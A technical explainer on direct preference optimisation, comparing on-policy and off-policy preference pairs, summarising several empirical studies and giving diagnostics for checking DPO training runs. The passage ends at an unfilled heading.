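The responses F, G and H have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy's probabilities are proportional to e^θ for F, e^(−θ) for G and 1 for H. The reference model has θ = 0, so it produces each response a third of the time. At β = 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0, apart from a shared constant. The table compares the DPO margins this policy allows with the true reward differences.

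| Pair | True gap | DPO's margin | Value of θ that fits the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| G over F | 1 | −2θ | −0.5 |
| G over H | 2 | −θ | −2 |
| F over H | 1 | θ | 1 |

No θ fits all three pairs. Comparisons of F with H correctly favour F, but the policy can raise F relative to H only by lowering G, the best response. DPO settles where the pulls from the three pairs balance:

n_FH · [σ(1) − σ(θ)] = 2 · n_GF · [σ(1) − σ(−2θ)] + n_GH · [σ(2) − σ(−θ)]

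Here each n is the number of comparisons of that pair, and the labels match the true preference probabilities exactly. The next table gives the solutions for three sets of counts, along with the policy in this class that maximises the penalised objective.

| Comparisons (G–F, G–H, F–H) | θ | F | G | H | Average reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
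| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| 5, 50, 5 | −1.32 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 2.55 | 2.14 |
| Best possible objective | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

When F–H comparisons dominate, DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward below the reference model's. This happens even with correct labels, unlimited comparisons, and a reference model that produces all three responses equally often, so label noise, scarce data, and poor coverage don't explain it. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward, because it can always keep the reference model unchanged.

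Equal counts don't work for every reference model. If the reference model has θ = 2 instead of 0, it produces F 87% of the time, G 2% and H 12%. Training on equal counts moves θ to 1.57. This raises H to 17% but G only to 3%, and the average reward falls from 1.90 to 1.87. Choosing counts that work reliably would require knowing the true rewards in advance.

A policy with one parameter is an extreme case. A language model usually has far more parameters than its dataset has responses, so it can fit almost any set of margins on the training pairs. The conflict arises across all possible prompts and responses, which far outnumber the model's parameters. The choice of pairs still affects which errors the model makes across them, but we can't tell from the one-parameter example how large those errors are.

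### AuxDPO

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, gives every training response an adjustable number δ. For each pair, it subtracts the rejected response's δ from the preferred response's and adds the difference to DPO's margin.

Without a restriction, these numbers could fit all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that

E_ref[δ(x,y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x)] = 0

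This lets δ absorb only the part of the reward that has no effect on the best small change to the policy. In the example, changing θ trades F against G, so F and G must have the same δ. With θ = −0.5 and δ equal to 2.5, 2.5 and 1 for F, G and H, their adjusted rewards are 2, 3 and 1. All three pairs fit perfectly, so the counts no longer affect the fit.

The paper proves that AuxDPO finds the best policy in the class when β is large enough to keep that policy near the reference model. At β = 1, AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only about half as far as the best policy does. Its average reward is 2.20, compared with 2.42 for the best policy.

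The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback or on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, then tested it on new MMLU-Pro questions. Before training, it answered 25.4% correctly.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback (%) | Trained on MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

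DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalises falls in the probability of preferred responses. AuxDPO did best in both settings, and its lead was larger when the training data came from elsewhere. Training Qwen3-0.6B on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its accuracy at ranking responses in the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 8% of its starting value, while training it with AuxDPO raised that accuracy by 18%.

These substantial gains may not come from the mechanism in the theory. In a large model, the gradients for different responses are normally linearly independent, so only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly on a finite dataset. The implementation replaces the constraint with a penalty on each batch and keeps δ away from zero. The extra numbers can then account for part of the margin needed to fit a single label, which would also limit overfitting. IPO, which limits the margin but does not address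 the policy class, gained 4.6 points over DPO after training on UltraFeedback.

### Choosing pairs to speed up learning

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a policy's shortfall from the optimal objective is at most its average error in the reward gap between two responses, one drawn from the optimal policy and one from the policy itself. Errors on responses that neither policy would produce do not add to this bound. This is a reason to prefer pairs from the current policy, or from a better one, over pairs from an unrelated model.

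Shi and colleagues also study how fast DPO corrects its errors. A pair's gradient is proportional to the difference between the true preference probability and the one the policy implies. When the margin is nearly right, this difference is about p(1 − p) times the error in the margin, so DPO corrects lopsided pairs more slowly than close ones. Sampling each pair in proportion to 1/[p(1 − p)] cancels the effect. If d is the reward gap, then

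1/[p(1 − p)] = 2 + e^d + e^(−d)

These weights come from mixing two kinds of pairs. In the first, both responses are drawn uniformly from all possible responses, which gives the term 2. In the second, one response is drawn with probability proportional to exp(r) and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r), which gives the remaining terms. The true reward r is unknown, so the practical version uses DPO's implicit reward instead.

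After T steps, the error in every gap is at most 0.588^T with uniform pairs and at most 0.611^(2^T − 1) with the mixture based on implicit rewards. After five steps, these bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002. Both samplers lead to the same policy at different speeds, as follows from the source-independence argument.

The theorem assumes a separate parameter for each response, exact gradients and true rewards between 0 and 1. In that range, the mixture samples pairs with the largest reward gap only 27% more often than pairs with equal rewards. If the gap were 4.6, it would have to sample those pairs 25 times as often as equal ones. Sampling at these rates would also equalise the standard errors of all the estimated gaps, since each pair's number of labels would be proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)].

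Feng and colleagues derive almost the same mixture by a different argument. In half of their pairs, both responses come from the current policy. In the rest, one response comes from the policy reweighted by exp(implicit reward) and the other from the policy reweighted by exp(−implicit reward). They prove that, in the exact version of this scheme, DPO's gradient points approximately in the direction that most improves the penalised objective under the true reward. Both papers report modest gains over sampling both responses from the current policy, though in each case the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results.

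*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why collecting pairs in rounds can help. In the worst case, reaching error ε with pairs sampled from the reference model takes a number of pairs proportional to C/ε², where C measures how poorly the reference model covers the optimal policy. If each round samples from the latest policy, the number is roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε), where R limits how far the optimal policy's parameters can be from the reference model's. C then multiplies log(R/ε) instead of 1/ε², because each round improves the coverage of the next.

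Estimating the reward gap between responses D and B with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 510 direct comparisons. Only 0.06% of random pairs from the reference model consist of D and B, so collecting that many comparisons takes about 850,000 pairs. A standard error of 1 takes about 8,500. If that rough estimate is enough to train a policy that produces D and B half the time each, about 1,000 more pairs from the new policy reduce the standard error to 0.1.

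The reference model in the loss must stay the same from round to round. Kim and colleagues point out that if each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the reweighting compounds, and after K rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(K · r/β). Ten rounds at β = 1 then give the optimal policy for β = 0.1, which produces D 98.7% of the time.

Well-designed off-policy pairs, like fresh samples, can avoid the problems caused by poor coverage. Kim and colleagues also draw half of each batch from a fixed distribution, chosen before training to limit the largest uncertainty about any response's reward. DPO then needs only two rounds, and the number of pairs it needs no longer depends on C. However, the theory assumes that the log-ratios are linear in a known set of features, and computing the distribution requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt.

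### Differential information and the choice of rejected responses

Many datasets label pairs by source, for instance by treating a strong model's responses as preferred and a weak model's as rejected. Let π_w and π_l be the two sources. Given only the two texts, Bayes' rule gives the probability that y₁ is the preferred one as

σ(log[π_w(y₁|x)/π_l(y₁|x)] − log[π_w(y₂|x)/π_l(y₂|x)])

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of log(π_w/π_l). With unlimited data, DPO therefore produces a policy proportional to π_ref · (π_w/π_l)^(1/β), regardless of how a human would judge the responses. Any systematic difference between the two sources' responses affects the reward. Suppose two responses differ only in their opening phrase, and the preferred source produces the first response twice as often as the second, while the rejected source produces both equally often. At β = 0.1, training multiplies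 the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000, compared with the reference model.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, work out which rejected responses would lead DPO to a chosen target policy π*. They assume that the preferred responses come from the reference model, which is roughly true after fine-tuning on them. The ideal distribution of rejected responses is then

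π_l(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_ref(y|x)/π*(y|x)]^β

If π* is the optimal RLHF policy, the Gibbs formula implies that rejected responses should be drawn in proportion to π_ref · exp(−r) for any β. In the example with four responses, 43% of rejected responses should be A, 10% B, 47% C and 0.01% D. Rejected responses should thus be worse than preferred ones on average but still include some good ones.

Developers disagree about whether the two responses in a pair should differ greatly or only slightly in quality. By this formula, the size of the difference has to match β. If the rejected responses come from π_ref · exp(−2r) instead, DPO produces the policy that would be optimal for half the β. A much weaker source of rejected responses can therefore push the policy too far from the reference model even when β seems suitable.

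The paper calls the normalised ratio of π* to π_ref the differential information distribution. It describes what the reference model has to learn to become the target. In a synthetic test with rejected responses drawn from the ideal distribution, DPO recovered the target more closely than four other preference losses. The test was built to satisfy the theory's condition, so it confirms the derivation but does not show that real datasets meet the condition. Developers also cannot calculate the ideal distribution for a real task, because it depends on the policy they are trying to find.

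Won and colleagues also argue that likelihood displacement occurs when the differential information is spread over many different responses, because learning it then flattens the policy and lowers the probability of the preferred responses. Learning information concentrated on a few responses sharpens the policy instead. Their experiments link spread-out information to better instruction following and concentrated information to better answers on knowledge questions. Their explanation concerns the target policy, whereas Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the model's hidden representations, so both causes could operate in the same run.

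## Experiments comparing on-policy and off-policy pairs

In experiments, capable chat models have usually gained more from pairs of their own recent responses, while weaker models have often gained more from pairs written by stronger models. A higher score after on-policy training may not be due to the pairs being on-policy, because pairs from different sources also tend to differ in quality, length and style, and sometimes in who labelled them.

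Many of these experiments compare online with offline training, a distinction separate from that between on-policy and off-policy pairs. Online training generates new pairs as the policy changes, while offline training uses a set fixed in advance. If the starting model produced that set, the pairs are on-policy at first and become increasingly off-policy as training changes the policy.

### Early comparisons of online and offline training

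In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that fresh samples help most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model. They used artificial rewards that depended only on a response's length. In one task, shorter was always better, so the policy had to move far from its usual responses. In another, the best length was the dataset's average, which the reference model already produced often.

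The first experiments used PPO and varied how many responses the policy generated between updates of the sampling model, from 64 to 256. Fresher samples shortened the responses faster in the first task, where short responses were best, and made little difference in the second, where responses of average length were best. Likewise, on-policy DPO learned faster than offline DPO and reached a better policy in the first task, but the two did about equally well in the second. A reward model fitted to the original preferences labelled the new pairs, so the advantage didn't come from new judgements.

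Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, looked for the cause of the gap. They used IPO, which gives the margin a finite target, on four public datasets of summaries and conversations. They relabelled all the pairs using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. The offline runs trained 770-million-parameter policies on these pairs. The online runs used the same loss, starting policy and fixed reference model, but the policy generated both responses in each pair, and a smaller preference model trained on the relabelled pairs chose between them.

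At the same KL divergence from the reference model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. This result is more convincing because the offline runs had two advantages. They used the simulated judge's own labels, while the online runs had only estimates of those labels. The researchers also tried several learning rates, penalty weights and training lengths for the offline runs, but used only one setting for the online runs.

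An online run of 4,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step, also produces 128,000 new pairs. To test whether having more, and more varied, pairs explained the gap, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. This helped little, except on the dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, and a small amount of shuffling did no harm. So the approximate order of the pairs mattered, at least for models of this size. With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled pairs narrowed on two of the three datasets.

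Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues trained a new policy offline on pairs in which both responses came from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate. The new policy was only slightly better than the starting model. Pairing responses from an early online checkpoint with responses from the final policy also worked poorly, even though the responses in each pair differed more. Pairing responses from the starting model with responses from the early checkpoint worked much better. Apparently, at least one response in each pair had to be one the starting model might have written.

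The ordinary offline pairs also met this condition, because the researchers had fine-tuned the starting model on both responses in every pair. The offline baseline was so closer to on-policy data than a public dataset usually is for a new model.

### How often to refresh the samples

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the model that generated the pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on mathematics problems and on general requests from users. For the mathematics problems, a program checked the answers, and each pair contained a correct solution and an incorrect one. For the general requests, a reward model scored several responses, and each pair contained the best and the worst.

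In the table, Math500 is a set of mathematics problems. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare the tested model's responses with those of a baseline model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures throughout are win rates adjusted for response length.

| Samples refreshed | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
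| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

Refreshing the samples improved results on every benchmark. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step. The longer interval can lower training costs because a developer can generate 100 steps' worth of responses in parallel while training continues. On general requests, refreshing every 100 steps was unstable, and Arena-Hard scores were higher with more frequent updates.

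The starting model generated the offline pairs, so this experiment compares fresh on-policy pairs with stale ones and does not test pairs from other models. The two conditions also differ in the number of distinct pairs. The runs on general requests used 1,000 prompts, with 32 per step for up to 1,500 steps, or up to 48 passes through the prompts. Online runs generate new responses on each pass, while offline runs repeat the same pairs. Since DPO's margins can grow without limit on a pair with one label, some of the 30-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 may come from this repetition. Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs rule out that explanation for their results.

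### The same pairs can help one model and harm another

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared pairs from the model being trained with pairs from other models. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a range of language models. They trained five models for two rounds, trying every order of on-policy and off-policy pairs. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pairs, and the reference model in each round was the checkpoint that round started from. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

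| Model | Start | Off | On | Off, off | Off, on | On, off | On, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

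Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through RLHF, did better with its own responses in every comparison. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, gained more from off-policy pairs at first. After one round of them, it gained far more from its own responses, and training in that order gave its best result by more than 9 points. The other three models did better with off-policy pairs throughout, but many of their differences were under one point and could be due to sampling error on the benchmark's 805 prompts.

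Sun, Li and colleagues explain this by proposing two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers and later needs high-quality responses to refine what it has learned. To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of being on-policy, they trained Zephyr on pairs generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were off-policy for Zephyr but resembled on-policy pairs in that both responses came from one model. In the first round, these pairs raised Zephyr's win rate to 13.5%, almost the same as with its own responses and well below the 20.8% from UltraFeedback's pairs. In the second round, after training on UltraFeedback's pairs, they raised it to 29.3%.

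In the second round, training on Zephyr's own responses scored 9.5 points higher than training on UltraFeedback's pairs. The control, which used Llama's responses, scored 5.5 points higher than UltraFeedback's pairs even though Llama's responses are also off-policy. Some of that 5.5-point gain may come from using new data, since the second UltraFeedback round appears to have reused the first round's pairs. The remaining 4 points are a better estimate than the full 9.5 of what Zephyr gained from training on its own responses, although Zephyr's and Llama's responses may also differ in quality.

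### Which response matters more

Developers who use off-policy pairs still have to choose which responses go in each pair. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They started from the supervised checkpoint of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and gathered five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked the five responses to each prompt.

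The supervised checkpoint had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 12.7%. When the rejected response was always the worst, changing the preferred response from the second-worst to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best, changing the rejected response from the second-best to the worst raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%. The same pattern appeared on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, with smaller gains.

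Improving the preferred response also widens the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in which they controlled the gap. The table gives the average scores from their reward model.

| Comparison | Preferred response's score | Gap in score | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar gap, better preferred responses | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 and 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 |
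| Similar gap, better preferred responses | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 and 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 |
| Same preferred responses, wider gap | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 |
| Same preferred responses, wider gap | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 |

The quality of the preferred response clearly mattered more here. But Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that the rejected response can matter a great deal when both come from the same model. They generated 200 responses per prompt from each of four models and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the best, the worst, the one closest to the mean score, and those closest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They tried all 21 possible pairings on four models, for a total of 84 DPO runs.

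The best pairing was usually a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than pairing the best response with the worst. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%. The model, prompts and scorer were the same, so the choice of pairing alone changed the win rate by more than 13 points, which is as large as many of the differences reported between on-policy and off-policy pairs.

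Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. The policy also got worse as they generated more responses. This fits the statistical argument that very lopsided pairs contain little information about the size of a gap. Another possible explanation is that the worst responses fail in ways the policy seldom repeats.

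Their recommended method prefers the best of all the generated responses and rejects the worst of 5 random ones. They describe the worst of 5 as a proxy for two standard deviations below the mean, but for a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 below, so the exact position can't be critical. With 400 responses per prompt, the method gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best of the 400 with the worst. An earlier experiment by other researchers had reached 48.2% with 5 responses per prompt, so most of the benefit of a larger sample seems to come from avoiding a bad rule for choosing pairs.

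### The case for off-policy pairs

Off-policy pairs are easy to reuse, and a developer can make them before the model to be trained exists. The strongest argument for them, however, is that they can improve a model even if both responses are worse than what the model already writes. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained the supervised checkpoint of Tülu 3 on pairs in which a response from a 3-billion-parameter model was preferred to one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting model matched the finished Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks, although Tülu 3 had relied on much stronger models for supervision. Supervised fine-tuning on weak responses, however, can make a model worse.

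This is possible because DPO, when fitted to pairs labelled by source, produces a policy proportional to π_ref · (π_w/π_l)^(1/β). Pan and colleagues derive the same formula without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose every response is either good or bad, β = 1, and the reference model gives a good response 50% of the time.

| Source of preferred responses | Source of rejected responses | Good responses after DPO |
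|---|---|---|
| A model that is good 30% of the time | A model that is good 10% of the time | 79% |
| A model that is good 30% of the time | The reference model, good 50% of the time | 30% |

In the first row, good responses are three times as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones, so training makes good responses more likely even though both sources are worse than the reference model. In the second row, the preferred responses are worse than the rejected ones, and training lowers the model's quality to that of the preferred responses. Weak preferred responses can therefore help when the rejected ones are weaker still, but not when the rejected ones come from the model being trained.

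Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve. The formula supports this only for some sources of rejected responses, such as the one in the second row. It also supports it for their experiment with fixed preferred responses and rejected responses sampled from the current policy. The average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's own samples is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1. When β is small, every pair's gradient weight stays close to 0.5, so the rejected responses contribute little to the gradient on average, and training is close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. In the test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred responses reached 35.8%.

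Their other results are compatible with the argument for weak pairs. Preferring the second-worst of five responses to the worst still doubled the AlpacaEval 2 win rate on UltraFeedback, from 12.7% to 25.8%. But the same pairing on Open Assistant 2 lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 74.3% to 66.5%.

Developers have used both on-policy and off-policy pairs. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta ran several rounds of DPO, mainly on the latest preference data, which it collected with the best models from earlier rounds. The Tülu 3 report (2024) describes a mixture of responses from the model being trained and from a pool of other models, with GPT-4o as the judge. For Olmo 3 (2025), the same institute adopted the approach of Geng and colleagues, treating responses from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters as preferred to those from one with 0.6 billion.

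Mixing on-policy and off-policy data may be a good compromise. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of an off-policy dataset with on-policy data. When the preferred responses were good, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 80.8% to 82.2%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.7%. When the preferred responses were poor, the win rate rose by only 2 points. Using 20% on-policy data gave no further improvement.

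### What else differs between the sources

An ideal comparison would change only where the responses came from. None of these experiments quite does that, but they leave different things uncontrolled.

| Experiment | Labels | Reference model | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Offline: the simulated judge. Online: a model fitted to its labels | Same and fixed | Separate tests of quality, variety and order |
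| Sun, Li and colleagues | Same preference model | Same rule in both cases, reset each round | Llama-3 control partly separates quality and variety from source |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | Same answer checker | Fixed offline, refreshed online | Same source at the start |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, general requests | Same reward model | Fixed in all runs | Same source at the start |

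Refreshing the reference model has much the same effect as lowering β. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the online versions refreshed it and the offline version didn't, so some of the 5-point gain on Math500 may come from the refreshed reference. The runs on general requests kept the original reference model and still showed a large gain, so online training can help without refreshing. Refreshing did make the mathematics runs more stable. Without it, responses were more likely to shrink to almost nothing, and accuracy fell when they did.

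Length is harder to rule out. Zephyr's responses on AlpacaEval 2 became 2.3 times as long after one round of training on off-policy pairs, and 1.6 times as long after one round on its own pairs. The benchmark adjusts for length, but we can't tell from the adjusted scores whether the model learned to give fuller answers or just learned what the judge likes. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs on general requests, the length bias favoured online training instead, because the reward model gave long responses higher scores and online training had more opportunity to exploit this. They chose checkpoints by reward per unit of length to limit the effect.

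None of these studies controlled for style. UltraFeedback includes responses from GPT-4, and the usual judge for AlpacaEval 2 is a version of GPT-4. If the judge gives higher scores to responses that resemble its own, off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback have an advantage that has little to do with DPO. This could be part of the reason they helped Zephyr so much in the first round, but it can't explain why Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better when trained on its own responses.

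The labeller can also be less reliable on one source of responses than another, and on-policy pairs are useful only as long as their labels are correct. Tang and colleagues found that their smaller preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the model's training responses.

### What happened to the log-ratios

Most of these studies report only how good the trained model's responses are. That is enough for choosing a training recipe, but not for judging whether the implicit reward is accurate. The few existing measurements of the reward's accuracy suggest that response quality and reward accuracy don't always go together.

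Tang and colleagues tracked the average log-ratio of the preferred responses in their original dataset. It fell in every run, online and offline, and fell furthest in the offline runs. They also used each policy's log-ratios to predict which response was preferred in pairs from that dataset. The predictions were correct for 60–70% of the pairs with the offline policies and for about half or fewer with the online policies, even though the online policies, which were trained on fresh samples, generated better responses.

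None of the online policies ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance at any point in training. These were small models trained with IPO, so the result may not hold for large models trained with DPO. Still, it is a reason to test the log-ratio on the kind of responses it will score before using it as a reward, rather than assume that on-policy training has made it accurate on them.

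Training on off-policy pairs doesn't always make the preferred response less likely. When Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B offline on pairs sampled from the reference model, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected responses fell on held-out data. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the log-ratios rose for preferred responses and fell for rejected ones. They suggest that UltraFeedback's responses are easier to tell apart because they often come from models of different ability. Their explanation fits the finding that displacement is worst for similar responses, although the two runs also differed in model size and prompts. In a small artificial problem with all pairs sampled from the reference model, they also found that preferred responses became more likely when there were few prompts and less likely when there were many.

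Sun, Li and colleagues recorded the difference in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses during training. The reference model is fixed within a round, so any change in this difference equals the change in the margin divided by β. The difference varied widely for UltraFeedback's pairs and stayed close to zero for pairs that came from a single model, whether that was the model being trained or Llama-3. The researchers use the difference to measure how varied the pairs are. But because they measured it during training, it partly reflects how far training had separated the two responses, which makes their evidence that weaker models need variety less direct than it appears.

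In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the log-probabilities of preferred responses didn't fall much when the samples were fresh or recently refreshed. Adding a term that rewarded the model for giving those responses high probability didn't help. None of the studies checked whether the fitted gaps were the right size, which would require pairs with known preference probabilities.

### When each source has done better

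A simple test predicts fairly well whether on-policy or off-policy pairs will help more. For each of 2,000 prompts, Sun, Li and colleagues take two responses from the current model and two from the off-policy dataset, and have the preference model compare them. If the current model's responses win more than half the comparisons, the test predicts that on-policy pairs will help more, and otherwise that off-policy pairs will. It takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training.

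Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses won 62% of these comparisons before training, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%. After one round of off-policy pairs, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and on-policy pairs became the better choice for it, as the test predicted. The test picked the better source in 14 of the 15 cases in the table of five models, though some of those differences were too small to mean much. The exception was Zephyr after a round of on-policy pairs, when its responses won 58% of the comparisons but off-policy pairs still helped more. The result depends on the judge, so a developer should run the test with the judge that will label the training pairs.

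On-policy pairs have done better under these conditions:

- The model's own responses already beat those in the available dataset.
- The best responses are unlikely under the reference model, but the policy can reach them in stages as it improves.
- The developer can refresh the samples during training. Every 10 steps was nearly as good as every step in most tests, and every 100 was enough in mathematics.
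- The labeller, whether a reward model or a program, stays accurate on the responses that the changing policy produces.

Off-policy pairs have done better, or as well at lower cost, under others:

- The model is weak, and its own responses usually lose to those in the dataset. One round of off-policy pairs may then be the best preparation for on-policy training, as it was for Zephyr.
- The preferred responses are of high quality, or the rejected ones come from a source that is reliably worse in the respects that matter.
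- The starting model could plausibly have written at least one response in each pair. Fine-tuning it on the dataset's responses first can help to ensure this.
- The target behaviour is already common under the reference model, in which case fresh samples add little.

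## Checking a training run and correcting it

DPO's loss falls both in runs that go well and in runs that damage the model, so developers need other measurements to distinguish them. Most of these reuse the four log-probabilities computed for each pair's loss. The rest require a few hundred new responses from the model.

### Before training

The first check compares the dataset's responses with the model's own. You sample one response from the starting model, without truncation, for each of several hundred training prompts. You then compute the reference model's log-probability for each sample, preferred response and rejected response. The averages for an invented dataset might look like this.

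| Responses | Tokens | Log-probability per response | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | 180 | −90 | −0.50 |
| Preferred | 240 | −312 | −1.30 |
| Rejected | 200 | −220 | −1.10 |

The model gives a typical token a probability of 0.61 in its own samples, but only 0.27 in the preferred responses and 0.33 in the rejected ones, so both are clearly off-policy.

The loss uses total log-probabilities, so the per-response figures matter. Here the reference model's log-probability is 92 lower for the preferred response than for the rejected one. The preferred response's 40 extra tokens, at −1.30 each, account for 52 of that difference, and wording accounts for the remaining 40.

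Plotting the whole distribution of this gap can reveal problem pairs that an average hides. In UltraFeedback, the reference model favours the rejected response in about 45% of pairs, so a similar share is not a concern. A long tail of gaps above 50 is more worrying, because at β = 0.1 the gradient on such a pair nearly vanishes before the policy makes the two responses equally likely.

A run can also be checked before the first update, when every log-ratio should be 0, every gradient weight 0.5 and the loss 0.693. Other values usually mean a bug, such as different prompt formats for the two models or dropout left on in one of them.

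### During training

Training code should log the preferred and rejected log-ratios as well as the margin. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that a margin can grow because the preferred response becomes more likely, because the rejected one becomes less likely, or because both become less likely and the rejected one falls further. The average of the two log-ratios measures their common shift, which does not affect the loss. Some fall in the preferred log-ratio is normal if developers fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses, for the reason that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues gave.

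The share of pairs with a gradient weight below 0.01 (a margin above 4.6) shows how much of the data has almost stopped affecting the model. If the preferred log-ratio is negative on many of these pairs, further training on them won't restore the probability of the preferred responses. Pairs whose weight stays above 0.99 are worth reading because some may be mislabeled.

Song and colleagues stress that measuring the KL divergence from the reference model requires fresh samples from the current policy. Every few hundred steps, a developer can sample 256 responses and average their log-ratios. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 20, the mean has a standard error of 1.25.

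Multiplying the divergence by β gives the rise in average reward needed to offset it. At β = 0.1, a divergence of 9 requires a rise of 0.9. At that reward gap, judges would choose the new response over the old one about 71% of the time. An average gap doesn't determine the win rate exactly, but this rough conversion can help identify a policy that has moved a long way for little benefit.

The length of the fresh samples is also worth recording. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B with DPO on Anthropic's preference data at β = 0.1, its responses became much longer during training, while its win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell substantially.

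### After training

Accuracy on the dataset's pairs doesn't show whether the implicit reward can rank what the model now writes. You can test that by sampling two responses from the trained policy for each of several hundred new prompts, having a trusted judge choose between them, and counting how often the implicit reward agrees. With 500 pairs, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so 53% agreement is compatible with guessing.

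Two samples from a well-trained policy may be almost equally good, and judges often disagree about such pairs, so an explicit reward model's score on the same pairs is a fairer standard than 100%. A low score means that the implicit reward shouldn't be used to label the next round of training data. The policy may still write well, as Tang and colleagues' online policies did. To find out whether the responses have improved, the judge has to compare them with the starting model's.

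### An invented log and its diagnosis

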